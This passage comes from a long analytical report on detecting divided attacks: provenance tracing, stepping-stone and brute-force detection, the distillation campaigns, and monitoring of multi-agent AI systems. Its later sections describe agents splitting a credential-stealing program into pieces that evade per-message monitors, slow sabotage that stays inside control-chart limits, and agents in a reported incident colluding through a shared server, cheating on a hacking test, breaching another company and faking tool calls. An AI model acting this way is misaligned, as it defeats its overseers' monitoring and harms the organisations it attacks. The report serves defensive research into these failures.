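| CADETS E3 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 8,804 |
| ClearScope E3 | 5 of 5 | 2 | 0.15 | 46 |
| THEIA E3 | 9 of 9 | 2 | 0.23 | 1,600 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to KAIROS, which is designed to flag windows of time rather than single nodes. Both sets of results could be right, because KAIROS may be fairly good at detecting that something happened in a given 15-minute window but bad at identifying which of thousands of nodes was responsible.

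Guerra and colleagues tried an even simpler method than Velox. It lists every program name and path in the training data and flags any process that isn't on the list. At thresholds they set in advance, the list did better than every learned detector on all four DARPA datasets they used, according to two measures that balance missed processes against false alarms. Velox had a precision of 88% on CADETS but found almost none of the attack's processes.

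THEIA was the only dataset on which a graph-based model clearly beat the other learned detectors. Its logs are also the most complete, with 87% of descriptive fields filled in, compared with 24% to 53% for the other datasets. Guerra and colleagues' own model also beat the list on THEIA once they lowered its threshold, but they chose that threshold using the test data.

The list succeeded largely because DARPA's red team often installed programs with new names. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who uses only software already on the machine could evade it. A plan made of normal steps would evade it this way, so these datasets are poor evidence of how well any detector would catch such a plan.

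Results on company data are worse. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on logs from the customers of two commercial security services. In one real attack, attackers hijacked more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. On one of those machines, KAIROS ranked a random malicious node above a random harmless one 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the other attack, an intruder had been stealing information since before anyone installed a detector, and KAIROS scored 48%.

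Only one detector, NodLink, did well on both attacks, scoring 92% and 94%. It looks for unusual commands, and the miners had disguised theirs with an encoding that harmless programs rarely used. But it also raised 39,830 false alarms on the mining data. On another machine, where the user's activity changed every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items. Researchers have also weakened detectors of this kind by making attacks imitate normal activity.

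None of these comparisons included HOLMES, so they neither confirm nor refute its results. They also mostly concern which nodes detectors choose as suspicious. An edge showing that one process launched another is still correct even if the detector gives both processes the wrong score.

### Joining steps that raised no alert

Causal tracing is useful for divided plans mainly because it can follow ordinary steps. In the earlier three-machine attack, the login to the file server raised no alert, so the alert correlator could only include it as a guess.

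With a provenance graph, an investigator can start from the database export, find the process on the file server that requested it, and trace that process to the login that launched it. This excludes harmless logins at about the same time, unless they led to the same process. If the login that launched the process came from the web server, the investigator can match the two ends of the connection and continue tracing there.

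Grouping steps by similarity can't reliably show which steps caused others, but a causal link doesn't prove that the steps are part of a harmful plan. Backups and scheduled reports also produce long causal chains across several machines, so the defender still has to decide which chains are harmful.

### Where the trail ends

A trace can only follow steps on machines whose activity was recorded. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a target's graph would have ended at an outside address. The attackers' framework linked Claude sessions to each other, but those links were probably in neither the target's logs nor Anthropic's.

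A trace also stops when a person carries the information. If an employee reads a password on one screen and types it into another machine, the log records two events with no link between them. The same happens with any channel that the log doesn't cover. HOLMES can't track information that moves without a request to the operating system, and Cheng and colleagues exclude covert channels from the attacks KAIROS is meant to detect. Both systems rely on logs that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

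A missing link can hide more than one step. If nothing connected the first two stages of the malicious-website attack to the rest, HOLMES would give those stages a score of about 108 instead of 1.16 million, far below the live test's threshold of 1,378. The later stages would barely count, because most of their rules require a link to a break-in. Milajerdi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who enter at several points can leave disconnected pieces. Connecting them would require evidence from outside the graph, such as signs that the same person controls the accounts involved.

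## Linking accounts, credentials and sessions to one actor

A trace through the logs stops when the records run out, for example at an outside address or a newly opened account. To trace the activity further, a defender has to find signs that one actor is behind several accounts, credentials or sessions. Defenders also need these links to combine weak signals, because a fusion center can sum scores only after someone has decided which ones belong to the same actor.

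Linking too few agents or too many makes collusion harder to detect. The 36 colluding agents in the earlier example raise their combined score by 18, which is 3 standard deviations for a group of that size. If the defender links only half of them, the excess falls to 2.1 standard deviations. If the defender links all 36 but also includes 108 harmless agents, it falls to 1.5, because the harmless agents add noise but no signal.

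When someone steals a key, the defender also has to separate the thief's sessions from the owner's. The evidence for a link is usually a shared trait, such as a payment card, a network address, a piece of software or a timing pattern. The evidence is stronger when fewer unrelated people share the trait.

### Two meanings of "correlation attack"

In anonymity research, a *correlation attack* unmasks a user by matching traffic patterns. The anonymity network Tor normally sends encrypted traffic through three relays, so that no single relay reveals both who the user is and which website they are visiting. But someone who can watch traffic both entering and leaving the network can compare the two. If bursts of data enter and similar bursts repeatedly leave a moment later, they probably belong to the same user.

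In security writing, "correlation attack" can also mean an attack that a defender can detect only by correlating events, such as a theft divided among several accounts. This is nearly the opposite of the meaning used for Tor, where the eavesdropper does the correlating, but a defender looking for a divided plan can borrow the eavesdropper's matching techniques.

*RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) describes two difficulties for the eavesdropper that also apply to the defender. Many streams of traffic have no counterpart in the data, because nobody records every entry and exit. Also, two people who visit the same website produce similar traffic, so the best match may belong to the wrong person.

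Their system also avoids comparing every pair of streams, which would take 10 billion comparisons with 100,000 streams on each side. A neural network converts each stream into a list of numbers and is trained to place streams from the same session close together. The system then sorts the outgoing streams into clusters and compares each incoming stream only with those in the nearest few clusters. An AI service with millions of accounts would need a similar shortcut. The shortcut saves computing time but does little to reduce false matches, because the pairs it keeps are the ones that look most alike.

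### Stepping stones

Intruders often reach their target by logging in through a chain of hijacked computers, called *stepping stones*. The target's logs show only the last computer in the chain.

In 2000, Zhang and Paxson, in *Detecting Stepping Stones*, proposed finding them by watching the link between a site and the internet. Encryption can hide what an intruder types, so they used timing. People type irregularly, and about a quarter of keystrokes come at least half a second after the previous one. When an intruder pauses and then presses a key, the connection into the stepping stone becomes active, and the connection out of it does so moments later. The algorithm works as follows:

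1. It marks a connection as idle after half a second without new data.
2. It counts a coincidence when two connections stop being idle within 80 milliseconds of each other.
3. It divides the coincidences by the number of idle periods in whichever connection had fewer, and keeps the pair if the result is at least 0.3.
4. It also requires several coincidences in a row, with the same connection going first each time.

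If two connections had 40 and 50 idle periods and 15 of these ended together, the ratio would be 15/40, or 0.375, so the pair would pass the third step.

Zhang and Paxson tested the timing algorithm on a day of traffic from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The 3,831 connections form about 7.3 million possible pairs. The researchers identified 23 real pairs by searching for identical lines of text and checking the results by hand. The algorithm found 21 of them with no false matches, and the two it missed lasted only 15 and 34 seconds. On a busier trace from the University of California at Berkeley, it missed five of the 47 pairs that the text search had found, but it found 32 that the text search had missed.

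Requiring several coincidences in a row greatly reduced false matches. When the algorithm searched the Berkeley trace for chains with hops that the monitor couldn't see, it produced 2,486 false matches if it accepted a single coincidence and none if it required four in a row.

However, many of the correct matches were harmless. Zhang and Paxson found that users at large sites routinely log in through intermediate computers for legitimate reasons, so a site also needs a policy on which login chains to allow.

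### Why delays can't hide a match forever

Zhang and Paxson acknowledged that an intruder could defeat the 80-millisecond rule by delaying traffic slightly longer than that, which a person typing would hardly notice. In 2002 David Donoho and five colleagues, including Paxson, showed that such delays have a limited effect if the intruder will wait only so long. The delays scramble the timing over short periods but leave the long-term pattern intact. Donoho and his colleagues separated the two using wavelets, which split a signal into fast and slow variation.

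Suppose an intruder sends an average of one keystroke per second at random times, and the stepping stone holds each one for up to ten seconds before passing it on. The outgoing connection then lags the incoming one only by the keystrokes still being held, rarely more than 20. If the outgoing connection is unrelated but has the same average rate, the typical gap between the two keystroke counts grows with the square root of time, reaching about 11 after a minute, 85 after an hour and 416 after a day. A defender can't distinguish the two cases after a minute but can after an hour.

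This argument holds only if the session is long, the delay is limited, and the stepping stone passes on most of what it receives. Donoho and colleagues found, though, that the long-term pattern could survive some dummy traffic. The limit on delay is reasonable for a person at a keyboard waiting for a reply, but software, including an AI agent, may be able to wait much longer. If the stepping stone could hold keystrokes for an hour, the gap could reach about 3,600, and an unrelated connection would take around 75 days to drift that far.

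The theory also doesn't predict how well a practical detector will work. In *Tracing the Chain*, Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) trained a neural network to match traffic at the boundary of a network. The table gives the share of related pairs that an improved version found when it falsely matched one unrelated pair in 100,000.

| Traffic | Real pairs found |
|---|---|
| SSH, a common encrypted login program | 94.6% |
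| A mixture of four kinds, including SSH and DNS | 41.3% |
| Data hidden in DNS requests, which normally look up website addresses | 0.4% |

The false positive rate must be low because real pairs are so rare. Mathews and colleagues give the example of a gateway that sees a million pairs of connections an hour, ten of which are real. A false positive rate of one in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms an hour. If the intruders used SSH, there would also be about nine correct alerts, so about half the alerts would be right.

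These figures are probably optimistic because all the traffic was simulated. Even the unrelated pairs came from other simulated intrusions, so the network never had to distinguish an intruder from an administrator doing ordinary work.

Delays also greatly reduced detection. The original version of the network found 71% of SSH pairs. When Mathews and colleagues doubled the number of packets with dummy traffic, it found 50%, and when they also delayed most packets by up to a second, it found 0.4%. One of the better current detectors therefore fails at delays that a person could easily tolerate. This is consistent with the 2002 result, which concerns what is possible with long enough observation.

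### Detecting a campaign before finding its members

A defender can start by matching pairs, or first check whether the site as a whole is under attack and then look for the participants.

Linking login attempts to one actor can help detect password guessing that is spread across many addresses. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a computer that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, including attempts from 138 different addresses. The attacking machines tried usernames in order, beginning with "aaa", in almost perfect synchronization. Common defensive programs ban an address after several failures, and the attacker seemed to be staying below that limit.

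In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), Javed and Paxson looked for such campaigns in eight years of login records from the Berkeley laboratory. They first removed the obvious attackers, machines that failed to log in to one server at least 20 times in an hour without succeeding. They then counted the failures in each batch of 100 login attempts across the whole site.

In ordinary use, a batch of login attempts had an average of 7 failures, with a standard deviation of 4.2. If the attempts were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 2.6. The actual figure is higher partly because people who have forgotten a password tend to fail several times in a row. Javed and Paxson therefore used a statistical model that allows for the extra variation, since a detector that ignored it would raise many false alarms about forgetful users.

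Their detector keeps a running total called a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. After each batch it calculates

new total = max(0, old total + failures − 12).

The 12 is the average of 7 plus an allowance of 5, and the detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds 20. An ordinary batch subtracts 5, so the total stays near zero. If an attack raises the average to 17 failures, each batch adds about 5 and the total passes 20 on the fifth batch, which takes about a day at this site. Chance could easily produce one batch with 17 failures, but it is much less likely to produce five in a row.

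The model predicts one false alarm per 3,720 batches. Javed and Paxson convert this to two a year, but at five batches a day it is about one every two years. When they ran the detector on records from which they had removed likely attackers, it raised 12 false alarms in eight years, which is still very manageable but about three times the predicted rate. Real users were probably somewhat less predictable than the model assumes.

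An alarm covers a period of time, so the next task is to work out who took part:

1. Estimate when the attack began by stepping back about five batches from the alarm.
2. Remove the machine with the most failures and check whether the alarm remains. About three quarters of the alarms disappeared at this step and were set aside as the work of a single machine.
3. Exclude anyone who had previously logged in from the same machine with the same username, or with one that differed by a single character.
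4. Look for what Javed and Paxson call "coordination glue" among the remaining machines.

In the last step, the researchers drew a line from each machine to every server or username it had tried. Machines controlled by one attacker should form a cluster, with many lines to the same servers or usernames and few to others. The researchers could do this by hand because so few alarms were left.

They ended up with 99 suspected attacks and judged nine to be false alarms. In 62 of the other 90, the machines tried the same set of servers, and in 25 they concentrated on "root", the standard name for an administrator's account. The researchers combined the attacks into 35 longer campaigns involving more than 9,000 machines. One campaign in the autumn of 2009 used 1,734 machines that each made fewer than six attempts an hour. Another used 88 machines and tried only six usernames, all of which existed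 at the laboratory. This last campaign appeared at none of the other sites the researchers checked, so it was almost certainly aimed at the laboratory.

Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of them. Javed and Paxson estimate that they labeled only 37 harmless machines as attackers. That number is hard to verify because they had no independent record of who the attackers were. They mostly assumed that a machine that never logged in successfully was hostile.

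A monitor that counted each machine's attempts across all the servers could have detected most of the campaigns, so detecting them did not usually require starting with the whole site. Only three would have evaded both that monitor and one that watched each server separately.

The method also becomes less sensitive as a site grows. At these settings, an attacker could make about 45 guesses a day without raising an alarm, or about 4,500 at a site with 100 times as many logins. Larger batches would recover some of the lost sensitivity, because random variation grows more slowly than the number of logins. But the detector would still miss an intruder with a stolen password, who causes no failed logins, so whoever sets up the detector has to choose a statistic that the attack will change.

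Investigators can also link machines by the attack software they run. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, argue that an attacker who spreads password guessing over many machines will probably install the same software on all of them. However, if the software is popular, this method could also link unrelated attackers.

### Coordinated accounts on social media

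Investigators can find coordinated social-media accounts with much the same kind of diagram. They draw a line from each account to every web link, image or phrase it posts, then look for accounts that share an unusual number of these items. Rare items should count for more, because a link shared by ten accounts out of a million is better evidence of a connection than one shared by 100,000. Investigators can also search for near-identical text, which catches accounts that change a few words in each post.

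Timing makes this evidence much stronger. Suppose 1,000 accounts each share the same two links once, at random times during a day. The chance that two particular accounts share the first link within ten seconds of each other is 0.023%, but there are about 500,000 pairs, so about 116 of them will do so by chance. The expected number of pairs that share both links within ten seconds of each other is only 0.03, so a few repeated coincidences are enough to rule out chance.

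Matching behavior across accounts can have an innocent shared cause. Members of a fan club may all get the same notification and post within seconds. Supporters of a petition may paste in the message that the organizers suggested, and radio stations with one owner may publish the same story automatically. These coincidences will keep repeating, so more data makes a genuine community look more suspicious, as it did with harmless agents working on one project.

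Some of these groups do coordinate, and legitimately. Shared links, timing and text can show that accounts act together, but not that one person controls them or that they are deceiving anyone. To establish control or deception, investigators need other evidence, such as a common device behind accounts that supposedly belong to strangers. It also helps to measure how similar accounts are within known, legitimate communities before deciding how much similarity is suspicious.

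### The distillation campaigns of 2026

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using it to copy Claude's abilities. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

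| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

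Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would be normal for a software developer. Individual requests could look ordinary too. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The evidence was the volume and repetition, as with the click farm in the earlier example. Finding it requires comparing the content of requests across many accounts, for example by clustering transcripts, which a later section covers.

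Anthropic claims that the accounts belonged together and that a particular company was behind them. The synchronized traffic and repeated prompts support the first claim, but the second depends much more on the metadata.

Resellers make both claims harder to establish. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from proxy services that operate large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Payment methods and network addresses may therefore identify the reseller and group everyone who bought from it. A company that used two resellers could look like two customers. Anthropic doesn't explain in detail how it told a reseller's customers apart.

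Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. After Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. A simultaneous change like this could help link accounts, but many ordinary customers also switch when a new model comes out. The strength of the evidence depends on how quickly those customers switched.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records or an estimate of how many accounts it might have linked wrongly, and its report includes no response from the three companies. It also competes with them, and it used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports. However, Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three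 US security agencies also accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation on an industrial scale, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American AI companies.

Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, although Anthropic's terms restrict using Claude's outputs to build competing models. But the officials' defense doesn't address who controlled the 24,000 accounts.

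## Monitoring a team of AI agents inside one organization

A company that runs its own AI agents can in principle log every message and tool call under the name of the agent responsible, so it mostly doesn't have to guess which accounts are linked. This makes it the easiest case for catching a plan split across agents, but the company still has to examine the right records together, in a form that reveals the harm.

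### Checking one message at a time

A common way to monitor agents is to check each message or tool call separately. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, studied attacks that split a malicious program among several agents. In their main tests, the attacker controls three pieces of text that pass through different agents. Each piece reads like part of an ordinary report, but a final agent joins the pieces and runs the result, a program that steals credentials.

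Hu and Wang call an attack *locally benign* if every piece looks harmless in the form the monitor sees, while the joined result is harmful. This alone doesn't defeat a monitor, because harmless-looking pieces may still differ statistically from real reports. The attacker also has to make them nearly indistinguishable from normal messages. For any monitor that sees one piece at a time, Hu and Wang prove that

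recall − false positive rate ≤ ε.

Here ε is the total variation distance between attack pieces and normal messages, which is the largest possible difference between the fraction of attack pieces and the fraction of normal messages that fall in the same set. The messages a monitor flags are one such set, so no monitor's recall can exceed its false positive rate by more than ε.

If ε is 0.02 and the monitor flags 5% of normal messages, it catches at most 7% of attack pieces. Raising an alarm when any of the three pieces looks suspicious could increase recall to at most 21%, but it would also flag about 14% of harmless reports if the errors are independent. The earlier example, in which two agents each posted a random bit, is the extreme case where ε is zero.

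The theorem doesn't establish whether real attacks can make ε that small. Hu and Wang tested this in an environment called Collaborative Shadows, keeping the final program the same and varying how much of it showed in each piece. When the pieces contained visibly encoded text, a statistical monitor ranked a random attack piece above a random normal one at least 86% of the time. When the pieces read like ordinary sentences, that rate fell to 60%, and the monitor caught only 2% to 3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. A check that followed data from untrusted sources to sensitive actions failed as soon as the visible link disappeared.

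They found the same pattern with a trained detector from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on AI agents. It ranked attack pieces correctly 82% to 84% of the time after simple splitting, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when the pieces were locally benign. This is better evidence than some of their other results. In one test, the pieces contained slices of program code. The statistical monitor did no better than chance, but a simple search for code in each piece identified every attack. Whether a piece is locally benign therefore depends on which monitor checks it.

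### Checking the joined result

Hu and Wang also ran the locally benign attack from start to finish on four models, with 50 attempts each. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Monitors that checked single pieces stopped none of the attacks, so the table gives the same success rate for those monitors as for no monitor.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, first run | Attacks that succeeded, second run | Success when a monitor read the joined, decoded result |
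|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 98% | 0% |

Hu and Wang interpret the first run as evidence that larger models carry out the attack more reliably. But one of the two small models rose from 58% in the first run to 100% in the second, which they attribute to different conditions for generating the text. The evidence for a trend with size is therefore weak, but the effect of reading the decoded result was the same in both runs.

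Joining the pieces wasn't enough to produce this effect. The next table shows how many of 50 attacks on Qwen2.5-14B each kind of monitor blocked at a 5% false positive rate.

| What the monitor could use | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Single pieces | 0 |
| All the pieces, without decoding | 0 |
| All the pieces and a set of standard decoders | 0 |
| All the pieces and a language model's guesses at the hidden content | 6 |
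| The whole record, read by AgentDojo's detector | 10 |
| The joined and decoded result | 50 |

Hu and Wang gave the successful monitor a description of how the attacker encoded the pieces, which a real defender usually wouldn't have. They present this monitor as an upper limit on what checking could achieve, rather than a usable defense.

The language model that guessed at the hidden content blocked only six attacks, but it considered 76% of attacks suspicious, compared with 34% of harmless runs. That false alarm rate is far too high to act on its reports directly, though under the Chair–Varshney rule each report of suspicion would add ln(0.76/0.34), or about 0.8, to the evidence for an attack.

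Another monitor, trained only on harmless runs, looked for the structure of program code in the joined text. It ranked attacks above harmless runs 87% of the time. When the harmless agents also wrote real code, that figure fell to 9%, because their code looked more like code than the scattered pieces did. The method would be nearly useless in a company whose agents write software.

### Judging a plan before it starts

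Many teams of agents have an orchestrator, a model that divides a request into subtasks and assigns them. The company can check the orchestrator's written plan before any agent acts. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, tested such a check.

In one case, an employee asks for live customer figures that board members can open on their own devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service that refreshes automatically. Each step is routine, but together they would send personal information outside the company without the data-protection agreement that company policy requires. This closely resembles the case of the three agents that leaked customer records to a delivery firm.

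For this check, Ahad and colleagues used a language model that they call a compositional intent verifier. It is given the whole plan and the company's policy, labels the plan "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and must cite the clause that the plan would break. They also used fixed rules to detect combinations such as a bulk read followed by a transfer to an outside destination.

Fourteen of the test requests were meant to produce forbidden plans, and all 42 of their subtasks passed the two safety classifiers that could have blocked them. The verifier labeled ten of the resulting plans unsafe and four uncertain. It labeled all eight harmless plans safe.

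Ahad and colleagues report that the verifier and the rules together detected all ten confirmed attacks. But they count an attack as confirmed only if the verifier labels it unsafe, so the verifier couldn't have missed one. If all 14 plans count as harmful, the verifier caught ten, the rules caught 12, and the two together caught 13. The result is still promising for the simple rules, which flagged none of the harmless plans.

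Eight harmless plans are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A verifier that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still have about a 6% chance of approving all eight. The verifier's confidence in its verdicts was also often low. Ahad and colleagues suggest automatically rejecting a plan if the verifier's confidence is above 0.85, but only four of the ten unsafe plans reached that level, so the other six would go to a human.

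They also claim to prove that no better classifier of single subtasks could close the gap, but their data make this doubtful. When they asked a language model to examine the steps one by one, it found a violation within a single step in all 14 cases. The classifiers that failed mostly look for toxic or dangerous text, so a monitor given the company's data policy might have caught many of these plans by checking each step separately.

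### Looking for the odd agent out

A plan check can't help when agents depart from the plan or never had one. The company then has to watch how the agents behave as a group. Zhou, Wang and Yang, in *GUARDIAN* (2025), do this for teams that discuss the same question over several rounds:

1. A language model converts each agent's answer in each round into a list of numbers.
2. The system builds a graph with a node for each agent in each round and an edge wherever one agent read another's previous answer.
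3. A neural network compresses this graph, including earlier rounds, and then tries to reconstruct the answers and edges.
4. The system removes the agent whose part of the graph the network reconstructs worst, and the others continue.

In one example, four agents had to work out how many red marbles were in a bag. Two answered 8, one answered 6, and one answered 5.950513. After the first round, the system removed the agent with the fractional answer, and after the second, it removed the agent that had answered 6. The remaining two agreed on 8, which was correct.

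Zhou and colleagues corrupted one agent in teams of four that were solving math problems with GPT-3.5. The teams got 32% of the answers right in an ordinary debate, 44% with the best competing method and 52% with GUARDIAN, which removes agents from the team. Depending on the test, between 8% and 31% of the agents it removed had done nothing wrong. When errors spread without an attacker, teams using GUARDIAN got 56% of the answers right with four agents and 46% with seven, which was still better than the competing methods.

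The method detects errors, and may detect a lone saboteur. Zhou and colleagues tested it against one corrupted agent or random tampering with messages, but not against a group of agents working together. If three of four agents agreed to give the same false answer, the honest one would probably look anomalous. The method also benefits when all the agents should reach the same answer, whereas agents in a company usually have different jobs.

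### Looking for change over time

Another approach compares a group of agents with its own past. Bridgeford and Helm's *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) introduced a method for testing whether single agents or whole groups had changed between two dates. Their real data covered one group of agents and one outside event.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) turned this into continuous monitoring. The monitor sends every agent the same questions at regular intervals and converts the answers into numbers. It uses these to place each agent at each time on a map, where agents with similar answers are close together. It then reduces the whole group's position at each time to a single number, and raises an alarm if the latest number is more than, say, three standard deviations from the average of earlier ones.

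The number of false alarms depends heavily on which earlier numbers are used to set the monitor's limits. In a simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. When Helm and colleagues calculated the limits once, from an early period, the agents' normal learning kept setting off alarms. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps eliminated most of these false alarms.

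They then made one agent give a fixed, useless reply increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When the increase took ten steps, the monitor with moving limits detected it. When it took 800 steps, the group's number mostly stayed within the limits, even though the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the group's number drifts upward by 0.005 standard deviations per step. The average of the last 200 steps lags the current value by about 100 steps, so the latest number is only about 0.5 standard deviations above it. After 800 steps the group has moved by 4 standard deviations without ever looking unusual. Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough change, up to some maximum shift, can evade any monitor with moving limits of this kind. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between flagging normal learning and missing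 slow sabotage.

Control charts detect drift, whatever its cause. They don't use the messages the agents send each other, so they can't show that two agents are cooperating. Agents that secretly worked together but answered the test questions normally would not trigger an alarm. The published version also builds its map from the complete history, including later observations, so a company would have to adapt it before using it live.

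### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large group of agents coordinated inside one company in 2026. The agents ran in separate environments that were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a server for downloading software, and many used the same credential for it. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on this server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and eventually they were using the server as a message board.

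Some of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved, which made up 22% of the test. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May. OpenAI then received three important alerts.

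| Alert | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An agent was scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | Heavy activity had made the server unavailable | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, rebuilt the server and removed the shared credential from new runs |
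| July 19 | Unusual requests involving the server's access roles | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. OpenAI's account is worse in one respect. It says responders identified the board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about it or understand its importance in early July. OpenAI had the relevant evidence, but its staff didn't combine it before agents created a new board on July 8, the day after the evaluations resumed.

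The connection to Hugging Face came from a shared trait, as in the previous section's linking methods. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials from its own investigation.

Researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after six days at OpenAI. It reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the second board, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

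The agents coordinated deliberately and discussed cheating and hacking openly in their written reasoning, so a monitor that read one transcript at a time could have caught many of them. OpenAI says its current monitor of such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but it is a judgment in hindsight, and OpenAI gives no false positive rate. At the time, OpenAI had concentrated this kind of monitoring on internal coding work rather than research runs.

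The incident also shows a problem with looking for agents that behave differently from the rest. METR found that more than 90% of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined in, so the unusual agents were the ones that did not join.

METR focused on July 7 to 13 and did not examine the earlier boards, the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems or the accuracy of OpenAI's report. Its data was missing a small part of the agents' activity. METR also doesn't know why many agents stopped at the same time early on July 12.

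The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents altered their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more sophisticated cases.

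### Trace identifiers and lineage

To find a divided plan in its logs, a company has to be able to retrieve all the steps together. Software engineers already have a way to do this, called *distributed tracing*. The system gives each request a trace identifier and attaches it to every step that follows, along with the number of the step that caused it. For the earlier leak of customer records, all three entries would carry the same trace identifier:

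| Step | Caused by | Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original request | Support | 4,000 customer records | File A |
| 2 | Step 1 | Formatting | File A | File B |
| 3 | Step 2 | Partner | File B | Upload to the delivery firm |

A monitor can start from the upload and follow the inputs back to the customer records, as with a provenance graph. The software that runs the agents should attach the identifiers, because an agent that attached its own could leave them out or copy another agent's.

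Trace identifiers wouldn't have connected the agents on OpenAI's message board, since they belonged to separate runs with separate requests. To connect them, a company also needs the *lineage* of everything on its shared services, meaning which agent wrote each item and which agents later read it. This requires a separate credential for each agent. In a test that is supposed to keep agents isolated, a monitor could then raise an alert whenever one agent reads something another wrote. This should cause few false alarms, because agents in such a test have almost no legitimate reason to read each other's writing. The rule would be useless for agents that normally exchange files.

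### Logs that agents can't edit

A log is weak evidence if the agents can change it, so the company should store it on a system that the agents have no permission to modify. It can also store a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that any later change becomes visible.

Neither measure would have exposed the false tool calls that METR found, because those entries were already false when the system recorded them. Detecting them requires a second record from outside the agent's environment, such as a log kept by the service that received the command. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the service received a different one, the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

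### Checking where the parts meet

The company should also check the agents' results when agents combine them, before anyone runs a program or sends a file. Hu and Wang's findings suggest checking as late as possible, when the content is in the form that the next program will use. A monitor at that point may not have to guess how the attacker encoded the pieces.

Sometimes a program outside the monitored system assembles the pieces of an attack. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a central monitor that has access to every agent's reasoning, actions and results, but not to that program. The defender can still stop the run before the agents' memory reaches the program, but only if the company controls how that memory leaves its system.

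### The cost and risk of a central record

Recording and reading all this is expensive. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 for each of its 1,300 transcripts. That included repeated analyses and experiments, so routine monitoring should cost much less per transcript. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning in every run where a model has access to tools, which suggests that it considers the cost acceptable. A smaller company might read everything only from the agents that handle sensitive data or can reach the internet.

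The more serious objection is that attackers could target a central record. It would contain customer data, internal messages and any passwords that agents use, so a single intruder could get all of them. An attacker could also use it to learn what the monitors detect. Agents in the OpenAI incident were already looking for logs to edit, though METR found that they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers.

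A company can reduce this risk by removing passwords from messages before storing them and by keeping the messages' contents separate from their lineage. It might keep the lineage for a year but delete the contents after a month. Investigators could still see that two agents had exchanged a file six months earlier, but they couldn't read the file to find out whether the exchange was harmful.

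## Monitoring across the customer accounts of an AI service

Unlike a company monitoring its own agents, an AI service can't look up which of its customers' accounts work together. It has to find one attacker's requests among those of millions of other people. To refuse those requests, it has to identify them within seconds, because it can't take back an answer it has already given.

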